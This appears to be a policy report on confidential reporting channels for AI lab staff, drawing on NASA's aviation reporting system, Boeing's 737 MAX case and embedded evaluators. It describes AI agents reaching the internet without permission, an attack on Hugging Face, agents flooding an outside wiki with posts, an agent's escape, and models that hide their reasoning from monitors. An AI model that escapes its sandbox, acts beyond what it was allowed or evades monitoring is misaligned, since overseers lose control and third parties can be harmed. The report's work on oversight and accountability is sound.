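Waiting to report would help conceal who made the report if knowledge of the result spread in the meantime. If 60 people had read about it three months later, the company would have 60 possible authors, and logs of who saw it early would no longer narrow them down. But hazards can develop in less than three months. OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face came in July.

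The recipient could instead pool reports and publish a warning only when staff at two or more companies had described the same problem. If four developers each had eight people who had seen such a result, 32 people could have contributed, and no developer could be sure that any of its own staff had done so. Pooling would also make a warning harder to dismiss. Wilson and colleagues argue that Boeing's whistleblowers had each seen a hazard but did not know about one another, so none could show how widespread the problems were. Psst, the non-profit that supports whistleblowers in technology, already invites people to deposit information "like pieces of a puzzle". However, pooling would never produce a warning about a fault that exists at only one company.

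The third option is to report a pattern instead of an event. A report that reviewers seldom check whether a model has hidden its actions could have come from any of hundreds of people. CHIRP does something similar when it cannot disguise a report from a small firm and writes a general editorial instead. However, a company can more easily dismiss a general complaint, and an outsider would struggle to check it.

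Pooled or general reports would work best as warnings to other developers. Anthropic, for example, needed only the broad lesson of the Hugging Face attack to search its own logs. Such reports would do less for an employee who wants an outside body to press their company to fix a particular fault, because managers usually remember who has already asked for the fix. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring could not have reported the same concern in secret afterwards. People in their position need protection that still works once the employer knows who they are.

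### What Boeing's engineers did

AI staff resemble the engineers who design aircraft more than the pilots who fly them. Both groups know about a product's weaknesses before the public uses it, and both work for the company that sells it. The Boeing 737 MAX case is therefore a closer comparison than ordinary ASRS reports.

Two of these aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had a new piece of software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions. On each flight a faulty sensor set MCAS off repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull up. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, traces what people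 at Boeing had known:

| Date | What people at Boeing knew or decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic" | Boeing did not tell the FAA, whose guidelines assume a response within four seconds |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid extra certification and pilot training | An employee who represented the FAA agreed |
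| 2015 | Another such representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS | Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials who did not know of the redesign agreed |
| 2016 | A representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | Boeing did not properly address them, and the representative did not tell the FAA |

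These engineers had more ways to report than AI staff have today. They could go to their managers, and federal law protected employees of aircraft manufacturers who reported violations. Some were authorised representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA permitted to check designs on its behalf. Four of them knew about the 2012 simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

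Fear may explain part of this. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. But the committee also acknowledged that Boeing was not required to share the simulator result, and that not every omission it documented broke FAA rules. Some representatives may have seen nothing they were supposed to report. A body like NASA could help here, because it accepts reports of hazards that break no rule.

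One manager did speak up, though about production rather than MCAS. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, told the head of the 737 programme by email that schedule pressure was damaging quality. They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that when he said the military would pause work over such problems, the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

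#### Who wrote to ASRS about the MAX

Five American pilots reported problems with the MAX's autopilot system to ASRS soon after the first crash, according to KETR's *Pilots Voiced Concerns To Federal Database About Boeing 737 Max 8 Jets* (2019). Fortune (2019) describes two flights on which the nose tilted down just after the pilots switched on an automated system and the aircraft recovered when they switched it off. These reports did not establish that MCAS was the cause. In November a captain called it "unconscionable" that the company and the authorities had let pilots fly without adequate training or full information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) notes that NASA logged this complaint after the FAA issued an emergency directive about the crash.

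Press accounts of these reports mention pilots and other crew members, but no Boeing engineers. NASA may still have received a report from an engineer, because it publishes only a minority of reports and removes the names. But the form is designed for flights, with boxes for airspace and weather, so an engineer with a worrying simulator result would be unlikely to think of using it. The pilots reported what they had experienced, while people at Boeing had known about weaknesses in the design for years.

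After the 737 MAX crashes, many whistleblowers gave information to the House committee, and one supplied the 2016 survey. Staff who know about a hazard may therefore be willing to tell outsiders, but the MAX case gives no example of staff doing so in time to prevent the crashes.

#### Boeing's reporting culture in 2024

Boeing had strong reasons to improve its internal channels after 346 deaths. In 2019 it opened Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for the staff who act on the FAA's behalf. A panel that Congress had ordered then reviewed the company. It conducted more than 250 interviews, and its report of February 2024, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, describes several remaining problems:

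- Employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up and preferred to tell their managers.
- Managers who decided pay and discipline might also investigate reports from within their own reporting chain, and some staff hesitated to report because they feared retaliation.
- Boeing did not consistently tell people what had come of their reports, or enter concerns that managers heard informally into its safety system.
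- A joint reporting programme with the FAA and the machinists' union existed in Washington state, but not at every site or for every group of staff.

The panel did not count reports or give percentages, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel found that a reorganisation had made retaliation harder, though managers could still punish people through pay and the order of layoffs. Boeing said it had taken important steps but "there is more work to do", according to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). One was to extend the joint programme to every Boeing site.

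Even at the regulator, both fear and doubt that anyone would act discouraged reporting. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, which the House committee cites, 49 per cent of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns, and 34 per cent named fear of retribution as a reason why colleagues did not report. Ganz and Koch regard the belief that nothing will happen as the main deterrent to whistleblowing.

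On this evidence, an outside body for AI staff would probably receive few reports at first. If Jasmine Wang was right that the 1,386 people who signed the 2026 petition for slower AI development made up 8 to 10 per cent of frontier lab employees, those labs employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people. If one in a hundred reported each year, the body would receive 140 to 170 reports, or about three a week. That rate is an assumption, because no published survey has asked a representative sample of AI staff whether they would use such a body. One respondent quoted by Wilson and colleagues thought journalists might be the best people to tell about an urgent concern, but would have preferred "more direct and structured channels if they existed".

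### What could replace the waiver

Four measures could make reporting safer for AI staff. Two need a legislature, and two need only the company's agreement.

#### A legal safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal or other penalties if they follow a set procedure. For AI staff, the law would name a recipient and protect any employee who sent it a safety concern in good faith. Bullock and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommended a secure government hotline or office with set procedures for handling AI disclosures. They argued that staff would have more reason to take the risk of reporting if they knew somebody would use the information.

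The law's definition of a danger would decide whether it covered near misses:

| Source of the wording | What it protects | The open connection, if no agent has used it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Warnings of catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Probably outside |
| Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security | Arguable |
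| The federal law for railway workers | Good-faith reports of a hazardous safety or security condition | Probably inside |

The railway wording comes closest to what NASA accepts from pilots. Grassley's bill has better prospects than a year ago, because in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, Sayidali and colleagues report. The amendment also covers contractors, who do some of the testing at AI companies.

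Ganz and Koch set out the fullest list of what such a law should contain. Many of their recommendations answer a particular reason for keeping quiet:

| What might stop an employee | What Ganz and Koch recommend |
|---|---|
| The danger breaks no law | Protect reports of dangers to public safety, health or national security, whatever their cause |
| The company says that finding risks was simply the employee's job | Protect reports that people make as part of their normal work |
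| A confidentiality agreement | Let the right to report override it, and ban compulsory private arbitration |
| Dismissal soon after reporting | Treat any punishment within 90 days as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise |
| Loss of shares | Include equity in compensation |
| Loss of a visa | Grant a temporary right to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe the report |
| A lawsuit by the company | Give immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected reports |

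They would also fine companies in proportion to revenue and make individual managers criminally liable for retaliation. They do not recommend protecting people who go to the press, because American law has no precedent for it.

These recommendations concern whistleblower disclosures. The guide's outside recipients are attorneys general, regulators, the police and members of Congress, most of whom can investigate or punish a company. It does not propose a body that would only collect and share lessons, the role NASA has in aviation safety reporting. A legislature could adopt the guide's protections and add such a body to the list of recipients.

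Legal protection can also come too late. The Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, although the law allows 60 days. Another three years passed before he gave his deposition, and he died by suicide on its third day. Wilson and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers go to federal court if the department has not decided their complaints within 180 days.

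#### A company covenant

A company could promise not to punish anyone for writing to a named recipient. Staff could enforce that promise if the company put it in their employment contracts, whereas an ordinary internal policy may give them no rights.

The covenant should also bar the company from using access logs to look for the author. Without that, the promise would have done little for the eight people in the example. A company would reasonably want to investigate real leaks, so the ban could apply only as long as the information has gone to no one but the recipient.

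The aircraft manufacturer Boeing signed such an agreement for a joint programme with its machinists and the FAA, but the large freight railways refused to sign one. The companies whose staff most need protection may be the least likely to sign.

#### Advance permission in contracts

A company could amend its confidentiality agreements to say what staff may send to the outside body without asking permission. The agreements might allow results of safety tests and details of gaps in monitoring and faults in test environments, but not source code, the model itself or working instructions for an attack. Staff would then know what they could share, which the three researchers OpenAI dismissed say they did not know.

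Permission of this kind would matter most if a charity received the reports, because OpenAI already lets staff go to government authorities but says nothing comparable about charities. The permission would protect an employee against a claim for breach of contract, but not against being treated coldly by a manager.

#### Legal privilege for the recipient's files

A promise of secrecy is weak if a court can order the recipient to hand over its files. A company suing a former employee might ask for them, as might someone suing the company. Legal privilege would stop courts from ordering their release. NASA relies mainly on deleting names quickly, but that would not be enough for AI staff if the details of a report narrowed its possible authors to three people. Australia's rules for REPCON, which restrict both disclosure and use of reports, are a better model.

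The privilege should cover the report and the recipient's notes, but not the events they describe. A court could then still order a developer to produce its own logs of a test described in the report.

### The companies' objection about secrets and security

AI developers have argued against whistleblower laws, saying that staff could expose trade secrets. Security is a more serious concern, because a file describing weaknesses at several leading developers would be a valuable target for hackers.

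Wilson and colleagues reply that staff can often describe a danger without giving away a secret. For example, an employee can report that a model hides its actions without revealing the method that produced it. If the secret is necessary evidence, the employee can give it to officials instead of the public. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects people who disclose secrets to government officials or lawyers to report a violation of the law. A federal safety rule for hazardous chemicals also requires employers to make trade secrets available to people who investigate incidents.

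The paper found few cases in which whistleblowers had damaged a company by revealing its secrets. In those cases, such as Theranos, whose blood tests did not work, the secret was part of the wrongdoing. But few AI staff have had a protected way to report, so the small number of harmful cases does not prove much.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act also would not cover an engineer who sent secret details to a charity, or who told officials about a danger that broke no law. Wilson and colleagues want Congress to extend it to significant risks to public welfare. The body receiving reports could reduce, but not eliminate, what a theft would expose by refusing code and attack instructions, and by destroying original reports after processing, as NASA does.

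Bullock and Arnold add that a secure channel also protects companies, because sensitive information would reach officials through a procedure designed to keep it from competitors. Without such a channel, the information may reach journalists, as the survey respondent suggested.

### Whether immunity would shield the companies

The other objection is that immunity for reporting would let developers escape responsibility. The reader who commented on Accascina's essay for CircleID doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same deal as pilots. The reader cited the Chinese company Alibaba as one example of how little the public hears. Its researchers first took their own agent's escape for an ordinary security incident, and later described it as an anecdote in a much longer paper.

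This is a strong objection to immunity for companies, but a safe harbour for staff would instead protect the engineer who reported the open connection from dismissal and lawsuits. The company would still have to compensate anyone its agent harmed and make any report the law required. Regulators could also use evidence they found elsewhere, as the FAA can when it investigates a pilot who has written to NASA. A channel for individuals would answer part of the reader's complaint, because the public would no longer depend entirely on companies to decide what to disclose.

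The limits of protection are harder to set for senior people. An executive who had knowingly skipped a safety check might file a report and then claim protection as a member of staff. Langhorne Bond raised a similar worry about pilots who filed to escape punishment, and the FAA's rules deny the waiver for deliberate violations. An AI safe harbour could likewise protect people from punishment for reporting a decision while leaving them responsible for making it.

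## Whether an outside body could act on the reports

Even if the law protects AI staff who report safety problems, and some of them come forward, the argument for an outside recipient still depends on whether it could use their reports to reduce risks. NASA's alerts work best when anyone can check the hazard and one organisation can fix it, as with a misprinted chart. Much of what AI staff warned about in 2026 was harder to act on, because they were predicting a danger or objecting to a decision managers had already made.

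### The main proposals

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, asked Congress to create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report harms that AI had caused and hazards that could plausibly cause harm, and could give their names to the hub's staff alone. The proposal would put the hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, because NIST, like NASA, works closely with companies and does not punish them. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year, compared with the roughly $3 million NASA pays its contractor to run ASRS.

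The hub would be less separate from enforcers than ASRS is. Its staff could investigate credible reports and tell the leaders of several departments about them. They might also pass incidents to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), while trying to limit retribution against organisations that had reported voluntarily. NASA, by contrast, refers only crimes and accidents. The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An engineer might therefore see little difference between telling the hub and telling the FTC.

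The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a similar plan by one of the same people, so the two plans are not independent endorsements. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto lists whistleblowers among the hub's intended users. He wants Congress to create the hub by statute, so that the law would guarantee its secrecy and survival. He also concedes that trust in NIST would not be enough and that staff would need separate protection against retaliation.

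Shrishak's 2023 proposal for reporting AI near misses follows ASRS most closely. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues reproduce it in a collection of writing on AI incidents. Reports would be voluntary and confidential, the form would be short, and people who reported would get limited immunity from fines. Before deleting their names, the recipient would have to give them proof that they had reported. Partly for that reason, Shrishak wants a trusted third party, not a regulator, to run the system. Immunity from fines would appeal more to a company than to its staff.

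MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024) argued for a telephone line. A hotline that only gave advice would avoid most of the difficulties below, because it would not pass any information on. AIWI's Third Opinion already offers AI staff a similar service.

The widest comparison with other industries is Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which covers nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and dams. They identified seven choices in designing a reporting system, such as who reports, who receives the report and whether reporting is compulsory. They found that few systems try both to learn from mistakes and to hold people accountable, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose reports would be most useful. They suggest building a separate system for each purpose, which supports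 the aviation model. But they left AI whistleblowing out of their study, so their advice mostly concerns reports of things that have already gone wrong.

### One report taken through NASA's steps

A hypothetical researcher at a frontier AI developer helps run a monitor, a program that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs that the model plans to break a rule. The company is about to train a new model that will do most of its thinking without writing it down. The monitor caught 90 of 100 planted violations by the current model but only 30 of 100 by a small prototype of the new one. The researcher concludes that nobody will be able to monitor the new model's reasoning. Managers have seen the result and are keeping to their schedule, so the researcher writes to an outside body that handles reports as NASA does.

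| Step at NASA | The monitoring report | Does the step work? |
|---|---|---|
| Return a dated receipt | The researcher can prove when they reported, which could help in a retaliation claim | Yes |
| Screen for crimes and accidents | There has been neither | Yes |
| Have two experienced analysts read it | Few people outside the developers could judge it | Only with rare specialists |
| Combine reports of the same event | There is no event, though colleagues might report the same plan | Partly |
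| Telephone the reporter | Analysts could ask how the test worked | Yes, if the company cannot trace the call |
| Code the report for searching | It counts as a hazard, with no time or place | Partly |
| Remove identifying detail | What remains may be common knowledge | Poorly |
| Alert whoever can fix the hazard | Only the company can, and its managers already know | Poorly |
| Publish the lesson | Competitors could learn about an unreleased design | Poorly |

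The recipient of a report needs to take more care than NASA does when telephoning the person who filed it, because the call could reveal who made the report. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

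#### A forecast instead of an event

The researcher's report gives the prototype's score, which anyone with access to the company's files could check. It also predicts that the full-sized model will escape monitoring, but the company may have reasons to doubt this. Engineers might improve the monitor before the launch, or the company might rely on software that watches what the model does instead of what it writes.

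Wei and Heim describe how danger develops from a hazard (a condition in a system) to a near miss to actual harm. The researcher's concern comes before all three, because the company has not yet built the model. NASA can wait for more reports of a confusing taxiway because aircraft will keep using it, but if the recipient of the researcher's report waits for evidence about the new model, the company may finish building it in the meantime.

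The recipient could at least ask people to separate what they have seen from what they expect. It could also keep the forecasts and check them a year later. Over time, this would show which kinds of staff warnings tend to come true, which nobody knows now.

#### Who could judge it

NASA's analysts can assess a misheard clearance because many of them have given or received thousands of clearances. No comparable group has retired from building models that hide their reasoning. The people best able to judge the researcher's test are employed by developers or a few small evaluation groups, and some have taken a side. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, wrote the proposal urging companies to avoid building such models.

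The cost of analysts would be manageable. If two analysts each spent a week on every report, the roughly 150 reports a year estimated earlier would take about 300 working weeks, or the time of six or seven people. Even if they earned as much as engineers at Anthropic, about $557,000 each, seven would cost less than $4 million a year. Finding seven qualified people with no job, contract or shares at a developer would be harder.

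#### What remains after removing the details

The recipient could tell other developers about the prototype in three ways:

| Wording of the warning | What other developers could do with it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's next model hides its reasoning, and the monitor's score fell from 90 to 30 | Run the same test and ask Company A about it | The company, its design and perhaps the author |
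| One design for hiding reasoning cut a monitor's score from 90 to 30 | Run the same test | A competitor is trying the design, and Company A will recognise its own figures |
| Some designs make reasoning harder to monitor | Very little, since specialists already say this | Nothing |

The middle version is the best compromise, but it might also do harm. Stein-Perlman and colleagues warn that sharing some incidents could speed up research in dangerous directions. If the hidden design also makes a model more capable, a competitor might read the notice and copy it. An aviation alert about a confusing taxiway doesn't carry this risk, because other airports have no reason to copy the layout.

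#### Who would receive the alert

NASA alerts an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA because one of them can remove the hazard. No American agency approves a new model before a company trains it, so whoever received the AI reports could alert only the company. That would help if managers had kept the test result from the board. The directors would learn nothing new if they had already heard the argument and accepted the risk, as OpenAI's leaders may have done with a similar design.

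A report of the open internet connection in the earlier example would go through the same steps easily. The connection is a fact about an existing system, and many security engineers could assess it. Other companies could learn to check that their sealed test environments are sealed without knowing which company left one open. Publishing that lesson would reveal little once the company had closed the connection. An outside body modelled on ASRS would therefore suit faults in testing and monitoring much better than disputes about which models to build.

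### Who could run it

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets four tests for a government body that receives safety information from AI developers. The body should be able to keep the information secure, understand it, respond to it with adequate resources and legal authority, and act impartially. When the reports come from staff, the body's legal authority to respond may discourage people from reporting, and security requires keeping its files from the employer's lawyers as well as from hackers.

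| Possible host | Independence | Expertise | Security clearance | Exposure to subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Independent of companies but not of the government of the day | Moderate to strong | Staff can hold it | Some, and public-records requests too |
| Non-profit evaluator | Independent on paper, but needs companies' permission to work | Strongest | Only for people whom an agency sponsors | High without a special law |
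| University | Depends on who funds the research | Strong in some departments | Uncommon | High without a special law |
| Industry consortium | Weak, since the members run it | Strong, through the members | Depends on the member | High without a special law |
| New statutory body | As strong as the statute makes it | None at first | Staff can hold it | Low if the statute grants privilege |

Security clearance would matter if an employee reported that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because officials might classify the details. It would not matter for the monitoring report or the open connection.

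NIST meets more of these tests than any other existing body, and its AI institute has technical staff. But NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, and a bill introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to that department within seven days, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. If NIST ran the confidential scheme, the department would receive both compulsory reports from companies and confidential ones from their staff. The FAA had a similar conflict of roles in 1975. NIST also answers to politicians, and President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", CNBC reports.

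Among non-profits, METR has the best record of handling developers' secrets. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, so one small organisation held sensitive information from four competitors. But METR works inside these companies by invitation. If it also took confidential complaints from their staff, it would have to press a company over a complaint while asking the same company for access.

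Universities might be more useful as a source of analysts than as hosts. Kolt and colleagues propose that independent experts in academia and civil society receive safety information and advise governments and developers on it.

An industry consortium such as the proposed SAFE exchange could start soonest. Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers who contribute information should receive it, which would give companies a reason to join but would leave outsiders without the lessons. Accascina, writing for CircleID, compares SAFE with the body that has coordinated internet addresses since the late 1990s. He argues that the private sector led that body effectively, but that it took about twenty years to win international legitimacy. A more immediate worry for staff would be that their own employer might help to run the consortium.

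A new statutory body could have the strongest legal protection, modeled on Australia's limits on disclosing and using REPCON reports. It would need an act of Congress and would have to recruit all its analysts.

NASA runs ASRS but pays a contractor to process the reports. NIST could likewise run a reporting body for AI, under a statute that protected its files, and pay a non-profit or a university to read the reports. The contractor should not depend on the developers for access or income, but that condition would currently rule out most of the people who know the subject best.

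### Compulsory company reports

A legislature could instead require companies to report their own incidents. Such a rule would not depend on an employee taking a risk, and the company can supply complete records where an employee may have seen only part of what happened. Wei and Heim list several such rules and proposals, including the EU AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents to national regulators.

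However, a compulsory report covers only what the law describes, and an incident in 2026 showed how much that can leave out. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour within weeks. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks.

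OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into either category. The posts may have harmed nobody, but other developers would want to hear about a near miss in which agents wrote to outside websites. An employee with somewhere to report the incident could have done so without first working out which category applied.

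Broader definitions would help. Moran's bill includes "safety incidents", which might have covered the wiki. The bill would probably not cover the researcher's monitoring report, because a plan to train a less transparent model is not an incident or a breach, and it is not clearly a dangerous capability.

Compulsory reporting also relies on the company to recognise what it has seen and report it honestly. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim. If he is right, a reporting law with penalties could have brought in many reports, but enforcers would also have needed a way to find the incidents the company left out, such as reports from staff.

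Wei and Heim give an aviation example of overlapping reporting channels. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one main system, but staff of the FAA's air traffic arm supplied 7 per cent of the total and added information to another 7 per cent. Wildlife strikes often leave physical evidence, so AI incidents would probably be harder to capture. Even so, the extra reports from a different group were useful.

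### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The other alternative is to place outside experts in the companies to look for problems themselves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders cannot see these procedures by testing the model. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it does this work, but its point about timing matches what OpenAI found in its own investigation.

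In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

#### What Anthropic has delivered

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

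Accenture's independence is open to question. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work. The two companies also announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

#### What OpenAI has delivered

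OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | OpenAI approves the staff it may speak to and can withhold some information |
| Transluce | A team spends six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
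| METR | It plans to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and to test OpenAI's monitoring | The work is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | Its researchers study what happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of this matches what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that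 no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The agreements still give outsiders more than they had before. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, can review models' raw reasoning and will disclose which of its requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered the assessors credible and their questions valuable, but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's commitment.

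Time may limit the evaluators as much as access does. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

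#### Evaluators and the monitoring report

Embedded evaluators could handle the researcher's concern much better than a body modelled on NASA. One of the four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its controls. A team with access to the prototype could rerun the test instead of relying on one person's account, and would have the expertise to judge the result.

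But a researcher at OpenAI might not be able to report a concern to Apollo's evaluators in confidence. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the Apollo team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to attest. These rules give OpenAI some protection against rumours and misunderstandings, but they make the evaluators unsuitable for receiving confidential reports, because OpenAI learns who came forward.

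The two arrangements could support each other. An outside body could receive the researcher's report, remove the name and suggest that evaluators test how well the monitor works on the prototype. If evaluators chose their own tests and ran many, the company could not easily tell which one had followed a tip. This is plausible because OpenAI has agreed to let METR set its own priorities within the training run it examines. The combined arrangement would need contracts that let evaluators accept outside suggestions without disclosing them, and no company has announced such terms.

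### Mistaken reports

A staff-only body would probably receive too few reports, since even a generous guess gives it about three a week, though developers might fear a flood of complaints from people who misunderstand what they have seen. The Federation of American Scientists' hub could receive far more, because the public could also use it to report discrimination, fraud and other harms. An engineer's warning about a test environment could get lost among those reports. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for separate groups, which would avoid this. The FAA already runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation staff.

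Some reports will be wrong. For example, a researcher may not know that another team has built a better monitor. The recipient could easily settle that by asking the company privately, whereas a public accusation could damage the company before anyone had checked. The recipient should therefore let the company reply before publishing anything, as Australia's REPCON does. CHIRP's record suggests that sorting reports is manageable, since it rejected only about one in nine in 2023-24.

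### Staff who go outside first

If an engineer reports the open connection to an outside body and tells nobody at work, the connection may stay open while the report waits for an analyst. Companies can reasonably object to that. The outside body would have to pass urgent faults to the company within hours, without the reporter's name, and urge people to use internal channels when they felt safe doing so, as CHIRP already does.

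Requiring staff to report internally first would expose the people who most need secrecy. OpenAI already accepts that its staff may go straight to government agencies. An outside body that receives near-miss reports would give them a milder option than reporting to an enforcement agency.

The form could also ask whether the person had already raised the problem at work and what happened. The answers would show how often internal channels fail because people are afraid to use them, and how often they fail because managers do not act.

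### A recipient that cannot stop anything

An AI reporting body with no power to act might collect warnings to as little effect as the FAA did before the collision near Reagan National Airport. The power to halt a test or a launch would solve this, but it would make the body a regulator. Staff would then have to decide whether a tentative worry justified reporting their colleagues to a regulator.

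A legislature could instead require the company to answer. The law might give a developer 14 days to say whether it accepts the report, what it will do and when. It might also let the body publish how many letters each developer had left unanswered, without their contents. OpenAI has already given Apollo and Transluce a similar right to say publicly how its restrictions affected their conclusions. Publishing this count would put some pressure on a company that neglects easily fixed faults, such as the open connection.

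It would do little about the new model, because the managers would answer on time that they had seen the prototype's score and accepted the risk. The researcher would then need someone with authority over the company, such as its board, a regulator or a legislature, and would need whistleblower protection to approach a regulator or legislature.
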